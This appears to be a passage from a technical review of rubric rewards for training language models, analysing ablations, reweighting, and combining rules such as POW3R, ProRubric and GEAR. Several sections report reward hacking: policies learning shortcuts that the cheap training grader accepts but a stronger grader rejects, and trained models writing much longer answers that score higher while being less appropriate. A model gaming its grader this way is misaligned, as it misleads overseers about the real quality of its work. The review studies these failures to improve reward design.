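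The model trained without importance labels scored highest. The labels may have been unhelpful, but the gap of 1.6 points is small, and the table has no error bars. Another run in the same paper, which also used reference answers and rubrics from the same language model, scored 35.9%. That is 1.3 points below the full-rubric run in the ablation, although the paper describes the two runs in almost the same terms.

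Bi and colleagues gave the full reward to any answer that met every factual criterion, however it was reasoned, so that the policy could find its own route to a correct answer. The process criteria counted only if at least one factual criterion failed. Removing them therefore does not change the reward for answers with all the facts right, and such answers should become more common as training goes on.

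Removing the process criteria also makes the factual criteria count for more. Suppose a rubric has 6 points for facts and 4 for process, and an answer misses only a factual criterion worth 2 points. The answer loses 0.2 of the reward under the full rubric, but 0.33 under the factual criteria alone. Because this trainer does not divide by the standard deviation, the larger penalty carries over into the update. Larger penalties for missing facts could have made up for the loss of the process criteria.

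The extended method uses the rubric for feedback as well as rewards. If none of the ordinary rollouts meets every criterion, the policy is shown which criteria its best answer failed, writes a revised answer and trains on that too. Leaving out the process criteria therefore removes both the feedback and the rewards based on them. The 0.6-point difference could come from losing either one, or from chance.

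Bi and colleagues say the ablation shows that each component makes an essential contribution. Differences of 0.2 and 0.6 points are weak support for that claim about the process criteria. The 12 benchmarks behind these averages mostly test whether the model reaches the right answer, so a model that reasoned less carefully but still answered correctly would score the same. The experiment therefore shows that the process criteria added little to accuracy, but not whether they improved the reasoning.

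### Research plans with half of the rubric missing

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, found much larger effects. They trained models to write research plans for goals taken from published papers. Each goal has ten criteria of its own. For a goal about improving the documentation of software tools, for example, one criterion is that the method must be fully automated. Seven general guidelines apply to every goal:

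- The plan handles all parts of the criterion.
- The solution is detailed and specific.
- The plan has no overlooked flaws.
- The rationale is well justified.
- The plan is efficient in cost and effort.
- The plan raises no ethical issues.
- Each part is consistent with the rest of the plan.

For each specific criterion, the grader finds the relevant part of the plan and lists any guidelines it violates. The criterion counts as met only if this list is empty. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus a penalty if the plan exceeds 750 words or has the wrong format.

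For the ablations, Goel and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B and used a related 30-billion-parameter model as the grader. Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger model, scored the resulting plans on a validation set. Before training, the model's plans met 12.0% of the criteria. Training with the whole rubric raised this to 29.7%. Training without the specific criteria raised it to 20.9%, and training without the guidelines raised it to 19.8%, so removing either group roughly halved the improvement.

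Some of this loss is expected because the test uses the same nested rubric as the training reward, so a model trained without one half of the rubric has been trained for only half of the test. Goel and colleagues plotted the scores for each guideline separately and found that training on the full rubric did better across them than training on either half. Even a model trained only on the guidelines scored lower on them than one trained on the full rubric. This apparent off-target effect could arise because the test judges each guideline on the part of the plan that addresses a specific criterion, so a plan that ignores the criterion can fail the guideline too.

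The removals also affected grading and training length. Without the guidelines, the grader no longer checked for violations, only whether the plan addressed each criterion. Goel and colleagues had found in early experiments that simple yes-or-no grading was less well grounded, so the drop in performance may partly reflect worse grading. They chose when to stop training by validation score, which gave 200 steps for the full rubric and 100 for each reduced version.

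To check that their own test did not favour the full rubric, Goel and colleagues also had language-model judges compare plans using the questions they had written for human experts. The table shows how often the judges chose the plan from the model trained on the full rubric.

| Question | Against guidelines only | Against specific criteria only |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 88.0% | 89.7% |
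| Sound | 85.3% | 90.3% |
| Likely to give better outcomes | 69.2% | 81.5% |
| Clear to execute | 60.3% | 74.8% |
| Feasible | 16.2% | 28.6% |
| Overall | 63.4% | 69.1% |

This comparison supports the claim that the specific criteria and the guidelines are both useful, but it gives little evidence of what each one does. Leaving out the guidelines hurt the plans' coverage of a goal's requirements just as much as leaving out the specific criteria did, although one would expect the specific criteria to matter more for coverage. The guidelines did matter more for clarity, as one would expect for a general quality.

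Even less intuitively, the judges usually found the model's plans less feasible when the training reward included the guideline on cost and effort. That guideline is close to how the judges assessed feasibility, which was by choosing the plan with fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity. Their feasibility judgments agreed only weakly with those of human experts, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. But experts showed a similar pattern when they compared plans from the 30-billion-parameter model before and after training on the full rubric. They preferred the trained model's plans overall in 70.0% of comparisons, but on feasibility in only 36.4%.

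The plans may have become more complicated because the grader used in training rewarded something other than efficiency, even though the reward included a guideline on it. As the larger model trained, this grader found its plans increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude-4-Sonnet found them less and less so. The guideline asking for detailed and specific solutions may also have encouraged extra steps. The experiment removed all seven guidelines at once, so it cannot show which of them made the plans more complicated.

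### From a useful group to the behaviour it produced

In the experiment on research plans, training with the full rubric raised the score by 17.7 points. Leaving out one group of criteria lowered the score by 8.8 points, and leaving out the other lowered it by 9.9. These losses total 18.7 points, close to the whole improvement, as would be expected if each group had a separate effect. It would be reasonable to credit each half of the rubric with about half of the gain in score, even though the judges' comparisons do not show a distinct behaviour for each.

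For the agent-safety rubric, by contrast, the effects of removing single dimensions add up to much less than the total improvement. The full rubric raised Qwen3-8B's safety score by 36.8 points, from 47.3 before training. Removing response safety and tool-use safety separately caused losses that total 17.7 points, but removing argument safety raised the score, which reduces the net loss to 11.5. More than 25 points of the improvement therefore can't be credited to any single dimension. Training on any three of the four dimensions still produced most of the gain, probably because several of them reward the same cautious behaviour.

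For the same reason, a small drop in score after removing a group of criteria does not mean that the group had little effect on the model. Bi and colleagues did not train a model on process criteria alone. Such a model might also have gained several points, since sound reasoning tends to lead to correct answers. If so, either type of criteria could produce the improvement alone, and removing just one would make little difference.

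Attributing an effect to a group of criteria also requires measuring the behaviour they target. For argument safety, this would be the share of tool calls with unsafe inputs. The programs in the agent-safety study could have counted these for the agent trained without that dimension, with almost no extra work. If unsafe inputs became more common while the overall safety score rose, that would suggest the criteria had been reducing unsafe inputs and the benchmarks had not captured the effect. For the medical pitfalls, the equivalent measure is how often answers contain the mistakes described in the criteria.

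*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric that divides three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 40 dimensions with 167 questions. The paper claims that developers can trace a rise in refusals to too much weight on safety, and can adjust one principle without affecting the others, but it reports no run with a principle removed or reweighted. Its experiments do show that the whole rubric is useful. After 100 training steps on 1,600 harmful prompts, attacks on six safety benchmarks succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 34.9% after the same number of steps of direct preference optimization.

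Their own reward rule makes the claim doubtful. The basic reward for an answer is the lower of its harmlessness score and the average of all three scores. Suppose an answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.8 for honesty and −0.4 for harmlessness. The average is 0.4, so the reward is −0.4, and raising helpfulness to 1.0 would not change it. If developers removed harmlessness and averaged the other two scores, the reward would rise to 0.8 and would then depend on helpfulness and honesty. The principles also overlap. Removing honesty would leave the dimensions "Accuracy" under helpfulness and "Avoidance of Misinformation" under harmlessness, so a model could stay fairly truthful without the honesty principle.

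None of these five papers removes a single written criterion. The seven guidelines for research plans would be good candidates for such a test, because their wording is the same for every goal and the grader already reports violations of each one. Training once without the guideline on cost and effort, and once without the guideline on detail, would show whether either one causes the more complicated plans.

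## What happens when criteria are reweighted or combined differently?

The experiments so far removed criteria from the rubric. A developer can also keep every criterion and change the weights, or keep the weights and change the rule that combines verdicts into a reward. Both changes are relevant to ablation, because removing a criterion amounts to setting its weight to zero, and the combining rule determines how that affects the other criteria.

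### A large change in weights

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a drastic reweighting. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions with roughly 30 criteria each, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on 34 consensus criteria written by physicians and not used in training. These criteria include, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

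Training on the ordinary weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that question. Two judges from different developers also compared answers without seeing any rubric, and they preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide.

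The researchers then repeated the training with new weights. They tripled the weight of critical criteria (13.5% of all criteria), set the weights of formatting criteria (7.2%) and duplicates (11.3%) to zero, and turned criteria about needless tests (2.6%) into penalties. Appropriateness was 25.3 and coverage was 32.0. Each figure is the average of three training runs, which typically differed by about 2 points, so the new weights had no detectable effect. Fixed and generated weights also gave similar results in the agent-safety experiments.

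This is partly because the reward was still a sum of many small terms. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the reweighting would have raised the critical ones from 13.5% to about 38% of the positive weight, with ordinary criteria still supplying the rest. An answer that missed one critical criterion could then have made up the loss by meeting three ordinary ones, whereas one would have been enough before the reweighting.

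Tripling the weight of a critical criterion also has no effect on questions where the criterion is saturated or unexplored. The paper does not break down the critical criteria by pass rate, so we can't tell how often this happened.

A third reason is that reweighting cannot add a requirement the rubric lacks. The training criteria required certain advice to appear in the answer, but none penalised burying it. In another run, the researchers added one criterion, worded the same for every question, that required the model to answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the answer to the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, and coverage also rose slightly.

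That run is close to a leave-one-out ablation of a single written criterion, since the two rubrics differ by only one line. The line carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. The grader judged that a little under half of the untrained model's answers met it, so it probably separated many rollouts from the start. Its wording is close to what the consensus criteria check, so the gain is less impressive as a remedy, though the line's effect is still clear.

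### Moving weight to the criteria that separate rollouts

The reweighting above followed a fixed idea of what matters in a medical answer. POW3R instead adjusts the weights to the policy's current behaviour. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) first sampled rollouts from two untrained models on 1,300 prompts. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were saturated, and another 20% to 33% were unexplored. Roughly half of the most heavily weighted criteria were in one of these two groups. The human-assigned weights were essentially uncorrelated with how much the verdicts varied.

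POW3R multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor. Leaving out a small constant, the target for that factor is

$$\alpha_j = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{\sigma_j}{\bar\sigma},\; 0.67,\; 1.5\right)$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts on criterion $j$ across the rollouts and $\bar\sigma$ is the weighted average of that figure over the criteria in the same category, such as completeness. Suppose a category has two criteria of equal weight, one that half the rollouts meet and one that all of them meet. Their factors come to 1.48 and 0.67, so the first criterion's share of the category rises from 50% to 69%. In practice the factor moves only a fifth of the way towards its target each time, and every category keeps the same total weight.

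Taking weight from a saturated criterion affects the advantages here only because the category's total weight is fixed. The weight moves to criteria whose verdicts vary, and these then count for more relative to criteria in other categories. Tyagi and colleagues also found that POW3R widened the spread of rewards within a group by 25% to 37%. GRPO divides by that spread, so most of the widening cancels. The change in relative weights remains, and some rollouts that had earned the same total in different ways are no longer tied.

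Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on HealthBench and three on a dataset of questions about images, with three runs per setting. POW3R had the best score in 24 of 30 comparisons. It beat the plain weighted sum on the main rubric score for all six models, by 1.6 to 3.1 points. Some of this gain came from giving categories equal weight, which raised scores by 0.8 to 1.7 points without any adaptive factors. On one of the image models, POW3R took a quarter to two fifths as many training steps to reach given validation scores.

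Two other teams have since compared POW3R with an ordinary sum:

| Test | Model | Plain sum | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and colleagues, HealthBench after training on HealthBench | Qwen3-8B | 29.9 | 31.5 |
| Yazdani and colleagues, average over four rubric datasets | Qwen3.5-4B | 73.8 | 74.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, HealthBench after training on other medical rubrics | Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 27.0 |

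The first two tests used new questions with rubrics of the same kind as in training. In another test, Yang and colleagues trained on RubricHub, a collection of machine-written rubrics, and tested on HealthBench's hardest questions with a stronger grader from a different developer. POW3R scored below the plain sum at every checkpoint they compared between steps 400 and 600. The two methods' best checkpoints scored about the same (31.0 for POW3R and 31.2 for the plain sum), so the difference arose as both policies declined from their peaks.

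Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R puts the most optimization pressure on criteria the policy is learning to exploit. When the policy finds a shortcut for satisfying a criterion, some rollouts use it and others do not, so the verdicts vary and POW3R raises that criterion's weight.

Consistent with this explanation, the training grader accepted and the stronger grader rejected 42.2% of all criteria in the test under POW3R, compared with 40.4% under the plain sum. A direct test would check whether POW3R gave larger factors to the criteria that the policy learned to exploit.

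The deficit may also be chance. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, except that they trained a smaller model twice with the same form of rubric dropout. Its two scores on this test, 23.1 and 26.2, differed by 3.1 points, which is much more than the 1.2-point deficit. Their version of POW3R also had no categories to balance, because RubricHub does not label them, and it recalculated the factors at every step without smoothing. Tyagi and colleagues used less than a third of the learning rate and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so their policies may never have reached the stage at which the decline begins. On present evidence, POW3R brings a modest gain on rubrics like those used in training, but nobody has shown that the gain carries over to different rubrics.

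### Weights that run against importance

POW3R assumes that the weights people assign reliably reflect what matters. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, tested this assumption on 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and programming tasks. For each task, a language model played five specialists, who voted on whether each criterion was essential. The researchers then correlated the votes with the weights. In 12 rubrics, every criterion received the same level of support, so no correlation could be calculated. In 10 of the other 48, the correlation was negative, meaning that criteria with fewer votes tended to carry more weight. The average correlation was positive but weak, at 0.195.

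A language model simulated the specialists, so these results show disagreement between the model and human experts, and the experts may sometimes have been right. Five votes produce many ties, and a slightly negative correlation in a short rubric could be due to chance. Even so, a criterion's weight is an uncertain guide to its importance and a poor guide to its influence on training.

Aich and colleagues also calculated that a response failing only the lowest-weighted essential criterion keeps, on average, 95% of the full score. A policy loses very little by missing such a requirement, and it can recover the loss elsewhere in the rubric.

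### What a criterion is worth under different rules

This kind of compensation is a property of sums. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$, and suppose all weights are positive. The expected reward is then the weighted average of these probabilities, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A small improvement on one criterion raises the reward in proportion to that criterion's weight, regardless of how hard the criterion is to meet or what else the answer contains. If correct triage and a reminder to drink fluids have the same weight, they add the same amount to the reward, although the reminder is far easier to produce.

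*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method called ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision. A group earns its combined weight, $v_k$, only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the criteria are independent of one another and $W$ is again the rubric's total weight, the derivative for criterion $i$ in group $k$ becomes

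$$\frac{v_k}{W}\;\times\prod_{\text{other criteria } j \text{ in group } k} p_j$$

The product is the probability that the policy meets all the other criteria in the group. A criterion therefore matters little in a group that the policy usually fails for other reasons, and a lot when it is the only one the policy fails.

In the rubric for the feverish child, suppose 20% of answers say when to seek emergency care (A), 60% explain home treatment (B) and 90% use plain language (C). A and B form one group, and C is separate.

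| Criterion | Weight | Share of answers meeting it | Rate under the sum | Rate with A and B grouped | Rate under either rule without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.45 | – |
| B | 1 | 60% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Under the sum, B and C are worth the same before and after A is removed. The rise from 0.25 to 0.50 comes only from dividing by a smaller total, and GRPO cancels this rescaling. With A and B grouped, B starts out worth 60% as much as C, because explaining home treatment adds no reward in the many answers that lack emergency advice. Removing A removes that condition, so B becomes worth as much as C. The reward would then favor explaining home treatment more strongly, though B's wording and weight have not changed.

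Grouping matters most for unexplored criteria, which no sampled response meets. Removing one has no effect when the reward is a sum. When every criterion in a group must hold, an unexplored criterion prevents any response from earning the group's reward, so removing it can allow all the others in the group to affect training. An ablation might then show a large change in behaviours that the removed criterion didn't cover.

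### The same criteria, scored together

To test whether the combining rule causes the loss of appropriateness, the researchers trained models on the original criteria, word for word, under other rules. In one control, the grader read each group of criteria, with the instruction that all must hold, and gave one verdict per group. In another, it read the whole list and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which is the implicit aggregation of Gunjal and colleagues. In ProRubric, by contrast, a language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause naming something that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care.

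| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
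| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Both controls recovered about a third or more of the lost appropriateness, and coverage rose too. All three runs of each control scored higher than every weighted-sum run. A judge from another developer gave lower scores throughout but also ranked both controls above the weighted sum. Limiting length made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the loss.

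In the successful versions, the grader judges several criteria together. It is less clear that requiring all of them to hold helped. The holistic score has no such requirement, and giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing verdicts. The paper therefore does not claim that strict conjunction is the better rule.

That also means the controls gave the grader a different task instead of multiplying its separate verdicts, and the grader may have become more sensitive to whether an answer works as a whole. Multiplying the original grader's verdicts would isolate the effect of the rule, although the reward might be too sparse to learn from. If a group had ten independent criteria, each met 80% of the time, only about 11% of answers would get any reward. Even ProRubric with a single group gave all rollouts the same reward for about two thirds of prompts, so the policy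 learned nothing from those prompts.

None of these rewards restored the appropriateness of the untrained model. Group scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group of criteria by meeting another, and ProRubric's answers remained about three times as long as the untrained model's. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 under the sum in the first 50 of 300 steps, but only to 50.3 under ProRubric. By step 300, it was 23.8 under the sum and 35.3 under ProRubric. An ablation comparing the two rules at step 50 would therefore find a larger difference than one comparing them at step 300.

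The extra criterion on answering what was asked helped under every rule, adding 8.2 points under the sum, 6.3 under ProRubric and 7.4 under the holistic score. In ProRubric it was outside the groups, so it did not depend on other criteria being met. A criterion inside a group might have had a different effect.

The results were weaker in science, where the researchers measured appropriateness differently, using four general questions such as whether an answer includes only helpful material. Training on the sum lowered this score by about 11 points. Grouping the original criteria, scoring them holistically or rewriting them one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Changing how the criteria were combined was therefore not enough, and the gain depended on rewriting them in groups.

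The science rubrics have only about 7.5 criteria per question, and many require an actual derivation, which a policy cannot satisfy just by mentioning a term. That leaves fewer easy points to offset a serious mistake. But subject and rubric style changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A summed reward also does not always do harm. In creative and practical writing, training on it raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the paper does not establish why.

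### Criteria that depend on one another

Grouping treats all the criteria in a group alike, although often only one of them is a condition for the others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents such conditions as a graph. A language model draws the graph once for each rubric, with arrows from each prerequisite to the criteria that depend on it. Some arrows mark weak or strong prerequisites, and others mark conditions for a criterion to apply at all. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

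The method, called GEAR, starts from the grader's score $s_i$ for each criterion, between 0 and 1, and discounts it if a prerequisite seems to be missing:

$$\hat q_i = s_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \bigl(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of prerequisites of criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s credit that remains when prerequisite $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an applicability condition. The reward is the weighted sum of the discounted scores.

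In the bicarbonate rubric, recommending the right first dose (5 points) could be a strong prerequisite for explaining why the first dose is only partial (4 points). An answer that recommends the wrong dose but includes the explanation would earn 4 points for the explanation under an ordinary sum and 0.8 under GEAR.

If the dosing criterion were removed from this graph, the right dose would no longer earn its 5 points, and the explanation would earn its full 4 points even beside a wrong dose. If the criterion stayed in the graph with a weight of zero, the right dose would still add 3.2 points to any answer containing the explanation, because the explanation would earn full credit only beside the right dose. Setting a criterion's weight to zero in a graph may therefore not end its reward for a behaviour, as it would in a plain sum.

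Lv and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks, averaging three runs for each setting. GEAR raised the average score from 66.4 to 72.6 for one model and from 66.6 to 73.9 for the other. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the answer from the model trained with GEAR over the one from the model trained with the ordinary sum in 72.9% of pairs, excluding ties.

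Ablations of the graph on the medical test suggest that its content matters:

| Combining rule | Medical score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 56.7 |
| GEAR with randomly rewired arrows | 55.8 |
| GEAR with one discount for all arrows | 60.4 |
| GEAR | 62.9 |
| Same graph, no credit if a prerequisite fails | 54.6 |

The researchers also wrote the prerequisites into the text of the dependent criteria and went back to an ordinary sum. Averaged over both models and all three tasks, this scored 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original text and 73.3 for GEAR. Clearer criteria alone therefore produced more than half of GEAR's improvement.

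The strict version of the graph did worse than the sum, whereas grouping the original criteria in the ProRubric experiments did better. One likely reason is that the strict graph acts on the grader's separate scores, so a single wrong score on a prerequisite removes credit for everything that depends on it. In the ProRubric control, the grader judged the group as a whole and could allow for a minor lapse.

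Much of GEAR's effect could also come simply from giving dependent criteria less weight overall. Even where the grader's scores supported both a criterion and its prerequisite, GEAR kept on average only 27% of the credit for the dependent criterion. In a smaller set of cases that people had labelled, it kept 65%. A training run that lowered these criteria's weights by a fixed amount, with no graph, would separate the two explanations.

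### Rewards based on the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with a method from educational testing, treating the criteria as exam questions that all measure one underlying quality. A small network takes each criterion as input and predicts its difficulty $b$ and its discrimination $a$, which is how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. An answer of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability $\Phi(a(z-b))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts on the answer, under a prior that most answers are of middling quality.

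Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with this rule than with a sum, averaged over four datasets. For two other models, the difference was at most 0.2 points in either direction. The trained models wrote shorter answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each setting had only one training run.

Under this rule, even a saturated criterion, one that all rollouts meet, can affect training. Meeting an easy criterion is stronger evidence of quality for an answer that otherwise looks weak than for one that already looks strong, so it can raise the rollouts' estimated qualities by different amounts. Removing the criterion can then change the gaps between those estimates, and so the advantages, which could not happen if the criterion scores were summed.

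## How does overlap between criteria hide the effect of removing one?

Most of the improvement in the agent-safety experiments could not be credited to any single dimension, probably because the dimensions overlapped. Overlap can make an important criterion look useless in an ablation, and how much of the criterion's effect it hides depends on why the criteria overlap.

### Why criteria overlap

Some criteria require the same thing in different words. Aich and colleagues use a thought experiment to find these duplicates. A criterion is redundant if removing it would change how points are allocated but not what the rubric evaluates. For example, in a medical rubric for a question about a common elbow injury in small children, one criterion requires the answer to state that the injury peaks between ages 2 and 3, and another requires the same age range in a separate sentence.

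Other criteria cover different qualities that good answers tend to have together. A business report can have accurate source figures and wrong calculations, but a careful author usually gets both right. The verdicts on the two criteria therefore tend to agree, even though neither repeats the other.

One criterion can also presuppose another. For example, a program can't pass its tests unless it compiles. Aich and colleagues do not count this as redundancy, because each criterion checks a distinct property. Lv and colleagues built their reward graph around such dependencies.

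When a response can meet one criterion only by also meeting another, the overlap hides the effect of removing the prerequisite but not the effect of removing the criterion that depends on it. Suppose a policy writes four programs for one task. One does not compile, two compile but fail the tests, and one compiles and passes. Each criterion is worth 1 point. With both criteria, the programs that compile have an average advantage 1.89 higher than the one that does not. Without the compiling criterion, the gap is still 0.77, because the program that passes the tests also compiles. Without the testing criterion, passing the tests earns nothing extra. The stage of training also matters, because while no program passes the tests, the compiling criterion supplies the whole signal and removing it leaves none.

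### A criterion and its copy

The effect of removing a criterion is hardest to see when the rubric still contains a duplicate of it. Suppose a rubric for the feverish child has three criteria worth 1 point each: when to seek emergency care (A), a reworded copy of that criterion (A2), and home treatment (B). The policy produces four answers, one for each combination of including or omitting emergency advice and home treatment, and the grader always gives A and A2 the same verdict.

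| Criteria in the rubric | Both behaviours | Emergency advice only | Home treatment only | Neither | Advantage gained by emergency advice | Advantage gained by home treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A2 and B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| A2 and B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The middle columns give each answer's total points. The last two columns show how much a behaviour raises an answer's advantage when the other behaviour stays the same.

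Removing A lowers the advantage for emergency advice from 1.79 to 1.41, and removing A2 instead has the same effect. In a leave-one-out ablation, each copy would therefore appear to contribute 0.37, or 0.75 together, although removing both lowers the advantage by the full 1.79. Removing A also raises the advantage for home treatment by 0.52, more than the advantage for emergency advice falls. An experimenter who did not know about A2 might wrongly conclude that A mainly suppresses advice on home treatment.

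Overlap can also hide a criterion's effect on the trained models. Suppose that 40% of answers give emergency advice after training on B alone, 68% after adding either copy of the duplicated criterion, and 70% after adding both. Removing one copy then shows an effect of 2 percentage points, while removing both shows an effect of 30. Group removal needs only one extra training run per group, but the experimenter must identify the group beforehand, and the result doesn't show how much each member contributed.

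The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, does divide it. It averages what a criterion adds over every order in which the criteria could join the rubric. If $v(S)$ is the rate of the behaviour after training on the set of criteria $S$, and the rubric has $n$ criteria, the share of criterion $k$ is

$$\mathrm{Sh}_k = \sum_{S \not\ni k} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

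If B always stays in the rubric, A adds 28 points when it joins before A2 and 2 points when it joins after. A's share is the average, 15 points, and A2 gets the other 15. These shares add up to the whole effect, but they do not predict the effect of removing one criterion, since dropping A would still reduce the gain by 2 points. A third copy would reduce each share to about 10 points even if the model's behaviour did not change.

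Using Shapley values to divide a training effect among criteria requires a trained model for every subset of criteria, although calculating them for a fixed set of answers takes far less compute. The four agent-safety dimensions have 15 non-empty subsets, and Loye and colleagues trained on five of them. Training on the other ten would be feasible, taking about 35 hours on the same eight GPUs. Dividing the effect of the seven guidelines for research plans would take 128 runs, and a rubric with 30 criteria has more than a billion subsets. Randomly sampling the orders in which criteria are added reduces the number of runs, but adds sampling error to the variation between training runs.

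### How closely verdicts agree in practice

Criteria can overlap without being exact duplicates, and the usual way to measure this is to correlate their verdicts. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had former management consultants score 210 reports that three AI agents wrote for 70 tasks, using five criteria scored from 0 to 3. A senior consultant had revised an earlier draft of the rubric so that its criteria would not overlap, but correlations between pairs of the final five still ranged from 0.45 (data integrity and format) to 0.74 (data integrity and the correct execution of calculations). Asthana and colleagues suggest that the five criteria measure two or three underlying qualities, though they have not yet run the factor analysis that would test this.

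We can use these correlations to estimate how an ablation changes the advantages. Take a rubric with two equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, each met by half of the rollouts, and let $r$ be the correlation between their verdicts. Rollouts that meet the first criterion have an average advantage $\sqrt{2(1+r)}$ higher than those that don't. After the first criterion is removed, this gap is $2r$. At a correlation of 0.45, the gap falls from 1.70 to 0.90, and at 0.74 it falls only from 1.87 to 1.48. Training would still favour most of the rollouts that meet the first criterion, because they also meet the second.

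The consulting figures probably overstate the problem for GRPO, because they pool different tasks and agents, so an easy task can raise all five scores at once. Yazdani and colleagues measured correlations within prompts, with 48 rollouts per prompt, and found average correlations of 0.04 to 0.12 across four datasets.

Small correlations add up when a rubric has many criteria. The medical rubrics in that study have about 30 criteria on average, and around 60% of them receive the same verdict on every rollout in a group of eight. That leaves about 12 that can affect the advantages. If those 12 had equal weights and equal spread, and every pair had the average medical correlation of 0.04, the rollouts that meet a criterion would keep about a third of their advantage after that criterion was removed.

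Yazdani and colleagues also tested this overlap directly by hiding the verdicts on one criterion and trying to recover them from the verdicts on the others. Given one rollout that met the hidden criterion and one that did not, their method identified the one that met it 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other criteria therefore carry some of the information in the hidden one, but far from all of it.

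The model's single quality score accounted for 72.8% to 85.3% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts, measured as mutual information, which is how much one verdict reveals about another. Most of the overlap is therefore what we would expect if better answers met more criteria, though a grader's general impression of an answer could produce the same pattern.

Duplicate criteria seem to explain part of the agreement that the quality score doesn't explain. Among the pairs of criteria with the most similar wording, 13.7% to 23.5% agreed more than the quality score predicted, compared with 10.3% to 12.2% expected by chance. Among the pairs with the least similar wording, the rate was close to chance.

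Two highly correlated criteria can both be necessary, because the few answers that meet one and fail the other can matter a great deal. In the consulting benchmark, a report had to reach a minimum average score, among other conditions, to count as acceptable. Data integrity and correct execution had the highest correlation of any pair of criteria, but each was sometimes the only one that kept a report from being accepted.

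### Removing half of the criteria at random

If criteria overlap, a policy should be able to learn much of what a rubric covers even when many of its criteria are missing. Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues that masks a random share of the criteria at each training step, provides large-scale evidence on this. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 29,000 medical or science prompts with machine-written rubrics, always keeping at least three criteria. Every 20 steps, they tested the medical models on 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations and the science models on 368 research questions from ResearchQA. The rubrics for both tests were entirely different from those used in training.

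Two graders scored each test answer. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the training rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, served as a reference. Without dropout, the largest medical model's scores from both graders rose at first. The reference score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

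Dropout had little effect on the peaks but reduced the later decline. The table shows the average reference scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
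| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Eleven of the 12 dropout runs scored higher than the matching run without dropout, and the other tied. This consistency is more convincing than the individual differences, most of which are smaller than the 3.1-point gap between two identical medical runs of the 4-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, the benefit lasted when Yang and colleagues extended training to two full passes through the data.

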